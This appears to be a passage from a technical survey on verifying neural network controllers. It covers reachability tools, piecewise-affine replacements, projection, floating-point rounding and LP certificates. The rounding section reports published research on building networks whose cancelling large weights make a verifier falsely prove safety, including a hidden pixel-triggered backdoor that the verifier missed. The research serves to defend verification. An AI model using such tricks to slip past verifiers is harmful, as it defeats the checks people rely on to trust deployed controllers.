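At t = 1, g equals σ(s). For Controller B, the corresponding equation is dy/dt = 0.8x(1 - y²) with y(0) = 0, and its solution at t = 1 is tanh(0.8x).

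Evaluating a layer therefore means solving a differential equation over one unit of artificial time while the plant's time is paused. The weights between layers become instantaneous resets of the variables. The network is then a hybrid system, which combines differential equations with jumps between modes. Verisig joins it to the plant and passes the result to Flow*, an existing tool that encloses the trajectories of hybrid systems. Flow* tracks the network and the plant together, so it preserves the dependence between them.

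#### The mountain car and the quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues first tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units and a tanh output. The car gets 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² at every step, where u is the controller's output. The task was to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting position between -0.6 and -0.4.

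They divided the interval into 13 parts because errors grew too quickly over the whole of it. Verisig proved the property on 12 of them, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each. The remaining part, from -0.6 to -0.59, contained a real failure, since a car that starts at -0.6 scores only 88. Reinforcement learning practitioners usually count the problem as solved if the average score over 100 runs is at least 90, and a controller with this weakness can still meet that standard.

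The other case study was a quadrotor with six state variables that follows a planned path between obstacles. Its controller had two hidden layers of 20 tanh units and chose among eight actions. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its plan over 30 control steps, for all 16 parts of the starting set. The runs took 11 to 59 minutes. The discrete actions made verification harder because the tool had to follow each action whenever the enclosure allowed more than one.

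#### Taylor models in place of integration

Solving a differential equation for every unit is slow. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), the same group removed this step by using Taylor models, which Flow* already used for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error. For each unit, the tool computes a range for the input, expands the activation around its midpoint, and bounds the error using the next derivative. It then combines the polynomials layer by layer.

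For Controller B with |x| ≤ 1, a cubic Taylor model of the control input is

u = -0.8x + 0.171x³ ± 0.035.

The next state is therefore 0.4x + 0.171x³ ± 0.035, a formula in terms of the original state that the tool can use in the next step. An expansion around zero would fail over the full interval [-2, 2], however many terms it had, because the Taylor series of tanh at zero converges only for |s| < π/2 ≈ 1.571 and the unit receives inputs up to 1.6. Dividing the interval into smaller parts solves this problem.

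The new version was about ten times faster on most tests. In one test, a car with a tanh controller has to keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. The controller had three hidden layers of 20 units. Verifying five seconds of driving took about 25 minutes for each part of the starting set, compared with more than nine hours before.

The error intervals still grow with each layer and each time step. In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues slow this growth in two ways. An upright box around a tilted set includes many states outside the set, so the tool rotates the set to line up with the axes before bounding each layer. When the error interval exceeds 1% of the set's total range, the tool also replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no separate error interval. The enlarged set then moves through later steps as a polynomial, which loses less precision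 than interval arithmetic.

### Measured comparisons on closed loops

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tools that enclose only the range of possible states from tools that enclose the function mapping initial states to later ones. Range methods can reuse existing network verifiers but lose track of which state goes with which input, as happened when the bound on Controller B's next state grew to ±3.322. Enclosing the function, as Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express do, keeps that information but requires more computation with polynomials.

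The Verisig 2.0 experiments cover 17 combinations of plant and controller, with 16 to 200 tanh or sigmoid units per layer. ReachNN* fits polynomials to samples of the network and bounds the error. NNV uses sets defined by linear constraints, which are exact for ReLU networks but not for tanh or sigmoid networks.

| Tool | Cases it could handle | Cases proved |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 16 |
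| Earlier Verisig | 17 | 11 |
| ReachNN* | 13 | 9 |
| NNV | 13 | 0 |

ReachNN* and NNV were not tried on four cases: Mountain Car with two different controllers, the quadrotor and a racing car. Despite its failures, NNV may still be a good tool for ReLU controllers, where its sets are exact and can be processed in parallel.

The abstract of the Verisig 2.0 paper reports speed-ups of up to 21 times over the earlier version and up to 268 times over ReachNN*. The 21-fold speed-up came from a case where Verisig 2.0 took 51 seconds on 40 processor cores and the earlier version, which cannot run in parallel, took 1,063 seconds. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds, about five times faster than the earlier version. ReachNN* used a graphics processor and was the fastest tool on that case, at 31 seconds. The 268-fold speed-up came from a plant with four state variables, where ReachNN* needed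 far more samples.

PWA abstraction is fast on small networks but scales poorly with depth. In the 2018 study, Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with a MILP that used about 100 linear pieces per sigmoid. They measured only the time taken to bound the output of networks with two to ten hidden layers. The MILP was faster on small networks and on wide ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly. The MILP's times were also erratic, with one nine-layer network taking much less time than an eight-layer one.

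The MILP did worse in the 2021 comparison on the braking car. It needed more than an hour for most starting sets, and the researchers stopped some runs after 24 hours. When it finished, its error was about ten times that of the Taylor models. The controller's inputs include the distance and the speed difference between the cars, which depend on the same underlying states. Giving the MILP a separate range for each input loses the connections between them.

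POLAR-Express extends the Taylor approach to any continuous activation, including ReLU, and processes the units of a layer in parallel. Wang and colleagues report that it was the fastest and most precise of seven tools on plants with up to 12 state variables. It is therefore a reasonable first choice for verifying a smooth controller on a nonlinear plant over a limited time.

The engineer can get a guarantee that holds for all time by combining linear bounds on the controller with an invariant set or a Lyapunov function, as Hyperlyve did for the robot arm and its tanh controller.

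## Replacing a controller with a piecewise-affine one, or projecting its output

An engineer who can change the controller can avoid much of the work of enclosing tanh curves. The most direct change is to deploy the straight-segment approximation instead of the tanh network, so that the proof applies directly to the deployed controller. The engineer can also fit a much simpler piecewise-affine policy, train a ReLU network from the start, force a network to be affine where it matters, or correct the network's output. These options differ in what the proof covers.

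### Fitting a simple policy to a network

REVEL, the reinforcement learning system of Anderson and colleagues, runs a neural network alongside a piecewise-affine policy called the shield. The shield comes with an invariant set that contains no unsafe state. At every step, a monitor uses a worst-case model of the plant to compute all the states that the network's proposed input could lead to next. The plant receives that input if all of these states lie in the invariant set, and the shield's input otherwise.

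For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the shield could be u = -0.56x with the invariant set [-2, 2]. Suppose the network is the modified Controller A with the narrow spike. At x = 1.007 it outputs 1.19, which would move the state to 2.40, outside the invariant set. The monitor rejects this input, and the plant receives the shield's -0.56 instead.

During training, the network starts as a copy of the shield and improves through ordinary gradient updates. REVEL then projects the improved controller onto the safe PWA policies to get a new shield. It does this by repeatedly splitting a region in two, fitting a safe linear law to each half, and keeping the splits that bring the new shield closer to the improved controller.

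A linear law is a matrix of gains, so REVEL can search for safe laws by adjusting the gains. It draws a box around the current gains and trims it until the verifier proves that every law inside is safe. It then takes a gradient step towards the network's behaviour and, if the step leaves the box, moves to the nearest point inside. For the example plant, u = -kx keeps [-2, 2] invariant exactly when k is between 0.2 and 2.2. The least-squares fit to Controller B has k ≈ 0.56, so the safety requirement does not change it.

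The two laws need not agree along the cut, so the shield's output can jump there. A ReLU network is continuous, so it could not exactly reproduce a shield with such a jump.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems. They compared it with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm that they gave a penalty for unsafe states, and CPO, which treats safety as a constraint during training. The table gives the average number of safety violations per training run for these two algorithms, and the time REVEL spent fitting shields:

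| Problem | Safety requirement | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL shield fitting (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Do not go over the left-hand crest | 0 | 3.6 | 89 |
| Road | Obey a speed limit | 0 | 0 | 157 |
| Road, 2D | Obey a speed limit | 113.4 | 70.8 | 325 |
| Noisy road | Obey a speed limit | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 213 |
| Noisy road, 2D | Obey a speed limit | 107.4 | 0 | 425 |
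| Obstacle beside the path | Avoid the obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 464 |
| Obstacle in the path | Avoid the obstacle | 96 | 118.6 | 361 |
| Pendulum | Limit the angular speed | 92.4 | 9,906 | 2 |
| Cruise control | Do not hit the car ahead | 4 | 673 | 1 |
| Car racing | Avoid the obstacle on a round trip | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 265 |

REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten problems. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. It also beat a version with a fixed shield on four problems, by a wide margin on mountain car and noisy road. But fitting shields lengthened training, taking 87% of the training time on average on the eight problems other than pendulum and cruise control.

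REVEL verifies the shield but never the network itself, so the proof covers the network only while the monitor is running. When Anderson and colleagues published the work in 2020, the best verifiers could not handle any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. The guarantee also lasts only for a fixed number of steps, and it depends on hand-built plant models that replace functions such as the sine with linear upper and lower bounds.

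### Keeping the network and checking an error band

A fitted law can support a proof about the original network if the proof also bounds the difference between them. On [-2, 2], the law u = -0.56x differs from Controller B by at most about 0.198. Under Controller B, the magnitude of the next state is therefore at most about 0.64|x| + 0.198, which never exceeds about 1.478 on this interval. This proves that [-2, 2] is invariant under Controller B itself, with no monitor.

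*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) applies this approach to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error. A second network replaces the camera and generates an 8 × 16 pixel image from the state and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the image generator and the controller form a ReLU network with seven layers. An exact list of its regions might be very long, since RPM took 44 hours on a similar taxiing loop.

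The method divides the state space into rectangular cells and fits one linear model of the network per cell. Each model has to hold wherever the aircraft might go during a time step, but computing where it might go requires a model. The method therefore simulates some trajectories first, draws a region around them and enlarges it. It then fits the model on that region by linear regression and adds a band wide enough to cover the model's differences from the network. A reachability tool computes where the aircraft can go under any steering command in the band. If the aircraft can leave the region, the method enlarges the region and repeats the fit and the reachability computation. The possible moves between cells form a graph, and searching it extends the analysis to unlimited time.

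The proof is valid only if the network's output really stays inside the band. This is the question in the LinearizeNN benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the verification competition. For a local model Ax + b, a verifier has to prove that

Ax + b + lower limit ≤ network output ≤ Ax + b + upper limit

at every point of the region. The competition's file format could not express a condition that links inputs to outputs, so the benchmark's designers added a skip connection that carries the inputs through to the output. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that existing tools struggled with these queries. Once a verifier has proved the bands, the result applies to the original network, although only for images that the generator can produce.

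### Training a ReLU network to copy a predictive controller

An engineer can train a ReLU network to imitate an existing MPC law and then check whether the network preserves the law's stability. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses two properties of the error e(x), the network's output minus the MPC input at state x. The error's largest size determines how close to the target the state is guaranteed to get. Its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which it can change with the state, determines whether the state then converges to the target.

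We can work out both thresholds for the example plant, with Controller A as the MPC law. In Controller A's middle region, the next state is 0.4x + e(x). If |e| never exceeds some bound ē < 0.6, every state in [-2, 2] stays there and approaches the interval of radius ē/0.6 around zero. That interval lies inside the middle region. If the Lipschitz constant there is L and e(0) = 0, then |e(x)| ≤ L|x| and

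|x⁺| ≤ (0.4 + L)|x|,

so the state converges to zero when L < 0.6.

Controller B passes both tests as a copy of Controller A. The error is at most 0.2384, and the error's Lipschitz constant on [-1.25, 1.25] is 0.8·tanh²(1), about 0.464. This proves convergence to zero. The earlier clipping argument showed convergence only to within 0.397 of zero because it used the error's size but not its Lipschitz constant.

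The conditions therefore don't require a ReLU network, but using ReLU allows both numbers to be computed exactly. The difference between two PWA functions is also PWA, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest difference in gain on any piece. Fabiani and Goulart compute it with one MILP and the largest error with another. The second MILP also returns the state with the largest error, which they suggest adding to the training data if the network fails.

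They tested the method on six systems of masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables. The networks had between 41 and 73 units. All six met the error condition, and four also met the slope condition. Explicit MPC finished computing its table within an hour for only two systems, while the largest-error calculation took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes for each of the six.

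With inputs limited to ±1, the error thresholds ranged from 0.47 to 1.78, far above the 0.001 that Schwan and colleagues found in their example. Fabiani and Goulart had chosen a setting that allows large errors but guarantees only very slow convergence. They also used numerical estimates for some of the constants that the thresholds depend on, so a formal certificate would need proved bounds on those constants.

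*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the error condition to plants with uncertain matrices and gives an explicit threshold. Suppose the original controller multiplies some measure of distance from the target by at most λ at each step, and an input error of size e adds at most τe to that measure. If the error stays below (ρ - λ)/τ for some ρ < 1, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target. For Controller A with the measure |x|/2, λ is 0.7 and τ is 0.5, so the threshold approaches 0.6 as ρ approaches 1, the same value as before.

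#### How large the network has to be

Li and You derived the first explicit bounds on a network size sufficient for closed-loop guarantees. They also had to keep the network within the input limits, because an MPC controller often operates exactly at a limit, where a small error can exceed it. Before training, they shrank the allowed set by a margin and projected the MPC inputs onto the smaller set. A network whose outputs stay within that margin of the projected inputs cannot exceed the real limits, so its outputs need no correction while the controller runs.

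The bounds are very pessimistic. For a plant with two state variables, they lead to a network with 2,223 layers and about 666,000 units per layer, or roughly 10¹⁵ parameters. Li and You trained a network with 177 parameters for the same plant. They used MILPs to prove that its output stays within 0.0000143 of the training targets and never exceeds 0.9991, below the limit of 1. The theory guarantees convergence to a set covering 1% of the area of the starting set, and in simulation the trajectories continued to the origin.

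According to the theorem, if the width stays fixed, halving the permitted error takes about twice the depth with two state variables and about 64 times the depth with 12. The practical approach is therefore to train a small network and then verify it.

A constant error limit is also stricter than necessary far from the target. Li and You propose scaling the network's input and output so that the permitted error shrinks near the target. On a system with 12 state variables, ordinary networks left the state about 0.0008 to 0.0009 from the target. Scaled networks of the same size, trained for two different target sets, left it 0.0000081 and 0.00000035 away. However, the scaling uses the norm of the state vector and a logarithm, so the complete controller is no longer piecewise affine. Li and You also suggest adding the linear control law that is optimal near the target, so that the network only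 has to learn a correction that vanishes there. This would keep the controller piecewise affine, but they leave it to future work.

### Forcing a network to be affine on a chosen polytope

Sometimes an engineer needs a simple formula in only one part of the state space, such as a strip next to an obstacle. In *POLICE*, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) train a ReLU network that is guaranteed to be affine on a chosen polytope. Their method relies on the fact that the network is affine on the whole polytope if each unit is either on at all the corners or off at all of them.

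This holds because each first-layer unit receives an affine function of the state, which takes its extreme values on the polytope at corners. A unit that is on at every corner is therefore on throughout the polytope, and likewise for units that are off at every corner. Each first-layer unit's output is then affine on the polytope, so the second layer also receives affine functions of the state, and the same argument applies to it and each later layer.

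Balestriero and LeCun describe this condition as necessary too, which is slightly too strong, because the network ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) equals x everywhere even though both its units switch at zero.

To enforce the condition, POLICE passes the corners through the network one layer at a time. If a unit is on at some corners and off at others, POLICE chooses the state that holds at most of them, or on if there is a tie. It then shifts the unit's constant just enough to give the unit that state at every corner.

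Applying this to a finished controller can ruin it. Suppose we want Controller A to be affine on [1, 2]. Its first unit receives 0.2 at x = 1 and -0.6 at x = 2, so the tie rule raises its constant by 0.6. The second unit is off at both corners and doesn't change. The output on [1, 2] is now 0.6 - 0.8x, as required, but the same formula applies down to x = -1.25. At x = 0 the controller outputs 0.6, and the closed loop settles at x = 1 instead of zero. Below -1.25 the output is 1.6, which exceeds the input limit.

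POLICE therefore applies the shifts at every training step, so that training can adjust the other weights to compensate. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests, this made each step 1.4 to 6.6 times slower. After training, the shifts become part of the network's constants, so the finished controller runs as fast as one without them.

The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of corners, so the choice of shape matters. With six state variables, a simplex has seven corners and a box has 64. With 20, a simplex has 21 and a box has more than a million. The original method is exact only for networks with piecewise-affine activations, and it handles one polytope at a time. *mPOLICE* (2025) extends it to several.

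*Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by making the policy affine on a polytope around the unsafe set. If the plant is also affine there, checking a linear safety condition at the corners proves it for the whole polytope. An earlier method, POLICEd RL, could enforce only constraints of relative degree 1, meaning that the control input directly affects how fast the constrained quantity changes. For a cart pushed by a motor, a speed limit has relative degree 1, while a position limit has relative degree 2 because the motor changes the position only by first changing the speed.

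With a position limit, braking at the boundary is too late, so Bouvier and colleagues use the affine region to slow the system down before it gets there. They prove that the constraint holds for deterministic systems, whatever learning algorithm trains the policy, and demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. The learner does not need the plant's equations, but a proof still has to assume something about how the plant behaves between tested states, because the plant's response, like a controller's output, could spike in a narrow region between them.

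### Projecting the control input

When the allowed inputs form a polytope, output projection replaces the network's output v with the input u that minimises |u - v|² subject to Gu ≤ h.

The result is a piecewise-affine function of v, for the same reason that explicit MPC is piecewise affine. Suppose we know which constraints are tight at the solution, and write them as Mu = m, leaving out any that are redundant. The nearest point is reached by moving from v at right angles to these constraints, so

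u = v - Mᵀλ, with λ = (MMᵀ)⁻¹(Mv - m).

Both λ and u are affine in v. The formula is correct where every entry of λ is at least zero and u satisfies the other constraints. These conditions are linear inequalities in v, so each set of tight constraints gives at most one polyhedral piece. A ReLU network followed by this projection is therefore piecewise affine too.

The simplest case is projecting v = -0.8x onto [-1, 1], with the limits written as u ≤ 1 and -u ≤ 1. If neither limit is tight, u = -0.8x, for x between -1.25 and 1.25. If the upper limit is tight, u = 1 and λ = -0.8x - 1, which is nonnegative when x ≤ -1.25. Similarly, the lower limit gives u = -1 for x ≥ 1.25. These are the three pieces of Controller A, so Controller A is exactly this projection.

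With several inputs, the projection has one piece for the interior of the polytope and one for every face, edge and corner. The diamond |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1 gives nine pieces, and a box of three inputs gives 27. On the diamond, the proposal (1, 0.6) exceeds the limit u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 by 0.6, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from each input and returns (0.7, 0.3).

Projection works equally well after a tanh network, because the projected input is allowed regardless of how the network computed its output. However, the combined controller is generally not piecewise affine, so a proof about the closed loop still needs the methods for smooth activations. Controller B's output always lies in [-1, 1], so projecting it onto that interval changes nothing.

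#### Limits that depend on the state

Since fixed input limits do not keep the state safe, the allowed set has to take the plant equation into account. For the example plant, that means requiring both

-1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and -2 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 2.

At x = 2, these conditions allow only inputs between -1 and -0.4. Projecting the controller's output onto the allowed inputs at each state keeps every trajectory that starts in [-2, 2] inside that interval, whichever network is used. The new limits are affine in the state, so a projected ReLU controller is still piecewise affine.

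Projection works only if the set always contains an allowed input. For the interval [-6, 6], no allowed input would meet the same conditions at x = 6, because keeping the state inside requires an input of -1.2 or less. Even when projection keeps the state safe, the state may not settle at 0. If a network always proposes 1, the projection takes the plant from 0 to 1 and then to 2, where it remains.

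The projection also has to be fast enough to run at every control step. Clipping to a box is immediate, but projecting onto a general polytope requires solving a small quadratic program or using an iterative method. Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, avoid both for robots that must limit contact force and speed. They use an explicit formula to derive the set of allowed actions from the current state of the robot's low-level controller, then project onto that set without online optimisation.

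#### Whether projection preserves a stability proof

Projecting the output of a network that approximates an MPC controller should not make the approximation worse. The MPC input is already in the allowed set, and projection onto a convex set never increases the Euclidean distance to a point in that set. Fabiani and Goulart use this property to apply their stability conditions to the projected network.

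However, they measure the error by its largest component or by the sum of its components' sizes, and for those measures the argument holds for boxes but not for every polytope. Suppose the allowed inputs form a line segment through the origin in the direction (2, 1), the MPC input is (0, 0) and the network proposes (1, 1). Projection gives (1.2, 0.6), so the largest component of the error grows from 1 to 1.2. With limits like these, the engineer should compute the error after projection. The problem does not arise for most actuators, because each input has its own limits and together these form a box.

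### What changing the activation costs

Controllers A and B provide a small direct comparison, because Controller A is the hard tanh version of Controller B. Suppose each step costs (x⁺)² + 0.5u², as in the derivation of Controller A, and the plant starts at x = 2:

| Controller | Total cost | Largest change in input between steps |
|---|---|---|
| A: -0.8x clipped to [-1, 1] | 3.69 | 0.46 |
| B: -tanh(0.8x) | 4.44 | 0.26 |
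| Steeper tanh: -tanh(1.2x) | 3.84 | 0.50 |

Controller A has the lowest cost, as expected, since it minimises the same cost one step ahead. Controller B has a cost about a fifth higher but changes its input more gently. Making the tanh steeper removes most of the cost difference and also the gentler behaviour, so in this example the gain matters more than the choice of activation.

Unlike the tanh controllers, Controller A also has kinks. A controller that acts at regular intervals already changes the control input in steps, so a kink adds no new jump. In continuous time, the control input stays continuous, but its rate of change can jump at a kink, which might matter for a flexible structure or a delicate actuator.

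On larger systems, ReLU copies of MPC controllers lose very little performance. Fabiani and Goulart simulated each of their six systems from 1,000 starting states and found average cost increases of roughly 0.00001% to 0.01%. The two networks that failed the slope condition did about as well as the others. On Li and You's 12-variable system, the ordinary ReLU networks had costs about 0.009% higher than MPC's from starting states near the edge of the starting set. But from states very close to the target, their costs over 1,000 steps were hundreds of times higher than MPC's, because the networks brought the system to rest slightly away from the target.

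These experiments favour ReLU because the MPC law they copy is piecewise affine. They compare ReLU networks with MPC, not with tanh networks, so they give little indication of how much performance a ReLU network would lose on a task where the best control law is curved. An engineer considering the change should train both kinds of network on the task and compare them. Replacing tanh with hard tanh in a finished network without retraining is riskier, because each unit's output can shift by up to 0.2384. For a unit with an output weight of 10, that shift could change the control input by more than 2.

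## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed controller

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but a deployed controller calculates with rounded ones. In 32-bit floating point, a common format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Each operation rounds its result to the nearest number that the format can hold. A property that is true of the network in real arithmetic can therefore fail on the running controller. Rounding inside the verifier can also cause it to report a false property as proved.

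### How rounding breaks a true statement

Controller A's output never exceeds 1 over the real numbers, but it can on a 32-bit processor, which stores 0.8 as about 0.800000012 and rounds after every operation. At x = -1.99999976, the rounding errors in the two units don't cancel, and the output is 1.00000012. If the processor computes h₁ - h₂ before subtracting 1, the output at the same state is exactly 1. Whether the deployed controller respects the limit therefore depends on the order of the additions, which a network file usually doesn't specify.

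Rounding can also flip a ReLU unit near a region boundary. Suppose a unit receives

16,777,216 + 1 - 16,777,216 - 0.5.

The exact sum is 0.5, so the unit is on. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding from left to right loses the 1. The result is then -0.5, and the unit is off. Because ReLU is continuous, the flip changes the unit's output by no more than the error in its input. Errors become serious only when large intermediate values make them large or large weights in later layers magnify them.

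Controller A has neither. Its total rounding error on [-2, 2] is less than one millionth, and the proof that [-2, 2] is invariant leaves a margin of 0.6, so that proof still holds. The claim that the output never exceeds 1 has no margin and fails.

MILP solvers also have tolerances. They typically accept constraint violations of around a millionth, and treat a 0-or-1 variable as settled once it is close enough to 0 or 1. Some of the resulting errors only cause false alarms. For example, if M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts d = 0.000001 as zero, the constraint h ≤ M·d lets a unit that is supposedly off output 1. Other errors cause false proofs. Rounding can make a case with a real violation look infeasible, so the solver discards it. A solver may also stop when the best value it has found is within, say, 0.01% of its upper bound, so a proof has to use the upper bound, not the best value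 found.

### Verified networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier, to prove that no small change to an image would change its label. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, found the permitted change that came closest to changing the label, and then randomly altered the pixels by about 0.0000002. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had proved this impossible.

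The numerical errors were small. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct label's score led by less than 0.00000083, and in 18 of these the image was misclassified before any random changes. The largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. The results depended heavily on the implementation, and Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

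An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one unit adds 1 to a huge number ω and then subtracts ω. The running network adds the terms in an order that keeps the 1, but the verifier loses it, so the error is 1, the full range of the output. They tried 8,500 parameter settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify reported a false property as proved every time.

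A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, but the attack can also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers the average weight is only about 6.5, and the attack still worked in the vast majority of cases. The same construction also hid a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. A slightly brighter pixel in the top left corner triggers the backdoor, and the verifier missed it.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the whole problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. It bounds how fast a classifier's scores can change with the image, and certifies an image if the winning score leads by enough. Murray still found false certificates, because the classifier itself runs in floating point. The table gives the size of the image changes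 involved:

| Arithmetic of the running network | Changes that refuted a certificate |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Changes in everyday use are between 0.141 and 0.3. At those sizes, Murray's search found no false certificate for any normally trained network.

Murray tampered with a digit classifier by adding a constant of a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The certificates stayed essentially the same, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had a counterexample at the usual size. With similar tampering, the search found counterexamples to 2.5% of the certificates on a dataset of clothing images and 7.9% on one of colour photographs.

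The same trick works on Controller A if the program adds 10,000,000 to the output and then subtracts it. This changes nothing in real arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 1 apart, so the output is rounded to -1, 0 or 1. The output is now 0 for any state within 0.625 of zero, so a small nonzero state grows by a fifth at each step until it leaves that range. The interval [-2, 2] is still invariant, but the state no longer settles at zero.

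Rounding is unlikely to matter for an honestly trained controller with a comfortable margin. But an authority that receives a controller from a vendor cannot assume it was trained honestly, and should at least check for large weights and constants that cancel.

### Margins and outward rounding

The simplest remedy is to prove the property with a margin that covers the rounding error. If rounding can change Controller A's output by at most a millionth, a proof that the real-number output stays below 0.999999 shows that the deployed output stays below 1. Controller A's real-number output does not stay below 0.999999, so an engineer would either clip the final output on the processor or allow an actuator limit slightly above 1.

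The margin must itself be proved large enough. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for input changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness up to 0.09999, because the verifier's error may exceed that difference. Murray instead derives a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the permitted range, and subtracts it from the winning score's lead. The method also checks that no intermediate value can overflow the number format.

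This loses little on most networks. Murray measures the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best version of the method kept at least 98.3% of that share on four image classifiers and 76.6% on a fifth. In 64-bit arithmetic it lost nothing, so moving a small controller to 64 bits may be the easiest fix. The theory covers only activations that a processor computes without rounding, such as ReLU and hard tanh, which excludes tanh and sigmoid.

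Rounding can also change the shape of a smooth activation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of softsign, an S-shaped curve that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in places when computed in 32 bits. A proof that relies on the curve never decreasing therefore needs a margin too. The paper tests tools that analyse the program's code directly, using 912 pieces of code ranging from single activations to whole networks. Such tools close the gap between the proof and the deployed code in principle, but according to Murray they solve few of the instances based on larger networks.

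With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed interval contains the exact value despite the verifier's own rounding errors. If the verifier also allows for the network's rounding, the final bounds cover the running controller. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

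Bounds of this kind hold only for the implementation they describe. Switching to Winograd convolution or a 16-bit accelerator can invalidate them. Even on one installation, deployed software can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, because of scheduling and merged operations (*TAO*, 2025). Tools can recover the order a system uses, but for a small controller it's easier to fix the order in the code.

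Jia and Rinard also suggest quantisation, which restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error. The verifier and the controller then compute the same function, but the engineer has to verify the quantised network, not the original.

### How a certificate for an LP bound works

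Even with these precautions, a reader may not want to trust a verifier with many thousands of lines of code. A certificate lets a much smaller program check the verifier's result.

Take the bound of 1.1125 that the triangle relaxation gave for Controller A's output. It follows from three constraints, each with a multiplier:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h₁ + 0.65x ≤ 1.3 | 1 |
| -h₂ ≤ 0 | 3/16 |
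| -h₂ - 0.8x ≤ 1 | 13/16 |

Multiplying an inequality by a nonnegative number keeps it true, and so does adding inequalities together. Here the x terms cancel and the sum is

h₁ - h₂ ≤ 1.3 + 13/16 = 2.1125.

Since u = -1 + h₁ - h₂, this proves u ≤ 1.1125. The certificate is the list of multipliers. A checker confirms that none is negative, that the left-hand sides add up to the claimed expression, and that the right-hand sides add up to no more than the claimed limit. With exact fractions, the check takes a few lines of code and involves no rounding.

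The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. Suppose the solver rounded 13/16 to 0.81 and returned 0.19 for the second constraint. The sum would then contain a leftover 0.002x, and the checker would reject it. Adding 0.002 times the constraint -x ≤ 2 removes the leftover term and proves a slightly looser bound, u ≤ 1.114.

A second type of certificate shows that a case is impossible. Suppose we want to prove that Controller A's output never reaches 1.05. After the split on the second unit, only the case with that unit off (h₂ = 0 and x ≥ -1.25) is left to settle, and a violation there would need h₁ ≥ 2.05. The tighter triangle gives h₁ + (8/13)x ≤ 16/13. Adding 8/13 times -x ≤ 1.25 and once -h₁ ≤ -2.05 gives

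0 ≤ -0.05,

which is false. No state can satisfy all three constraints, so the case contains no violation. Mathematicians call such a list of multipliers a Farkas certificate.

Gokavarapu's paper of December 2025 proves that both checks are sound, and that they are complete for linear constraints with rational coefficients. If the constraints have a solution and the linear expression has a finite maximum, a certificate with rational multipliers proves that maximum exactly. The paper also proves that if the constraints have no solution, a Farkas certificate exists with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. The contradiction above has two variables, x and h₁, and uses three multipliers.

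The size result applies to each case separately, so a proof with a million cases still needs a million certificates. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that records every split and has a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker must also confirm that the splits cover every case. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) stores each certificate with the on/off assumptions it used, so a verifier can reuse the contradiction wherever those assumptions recur. Gokavarapu's examples have only one or two ReLUs each, so they can be checked by hand but do not show how large the files become for a real controller.

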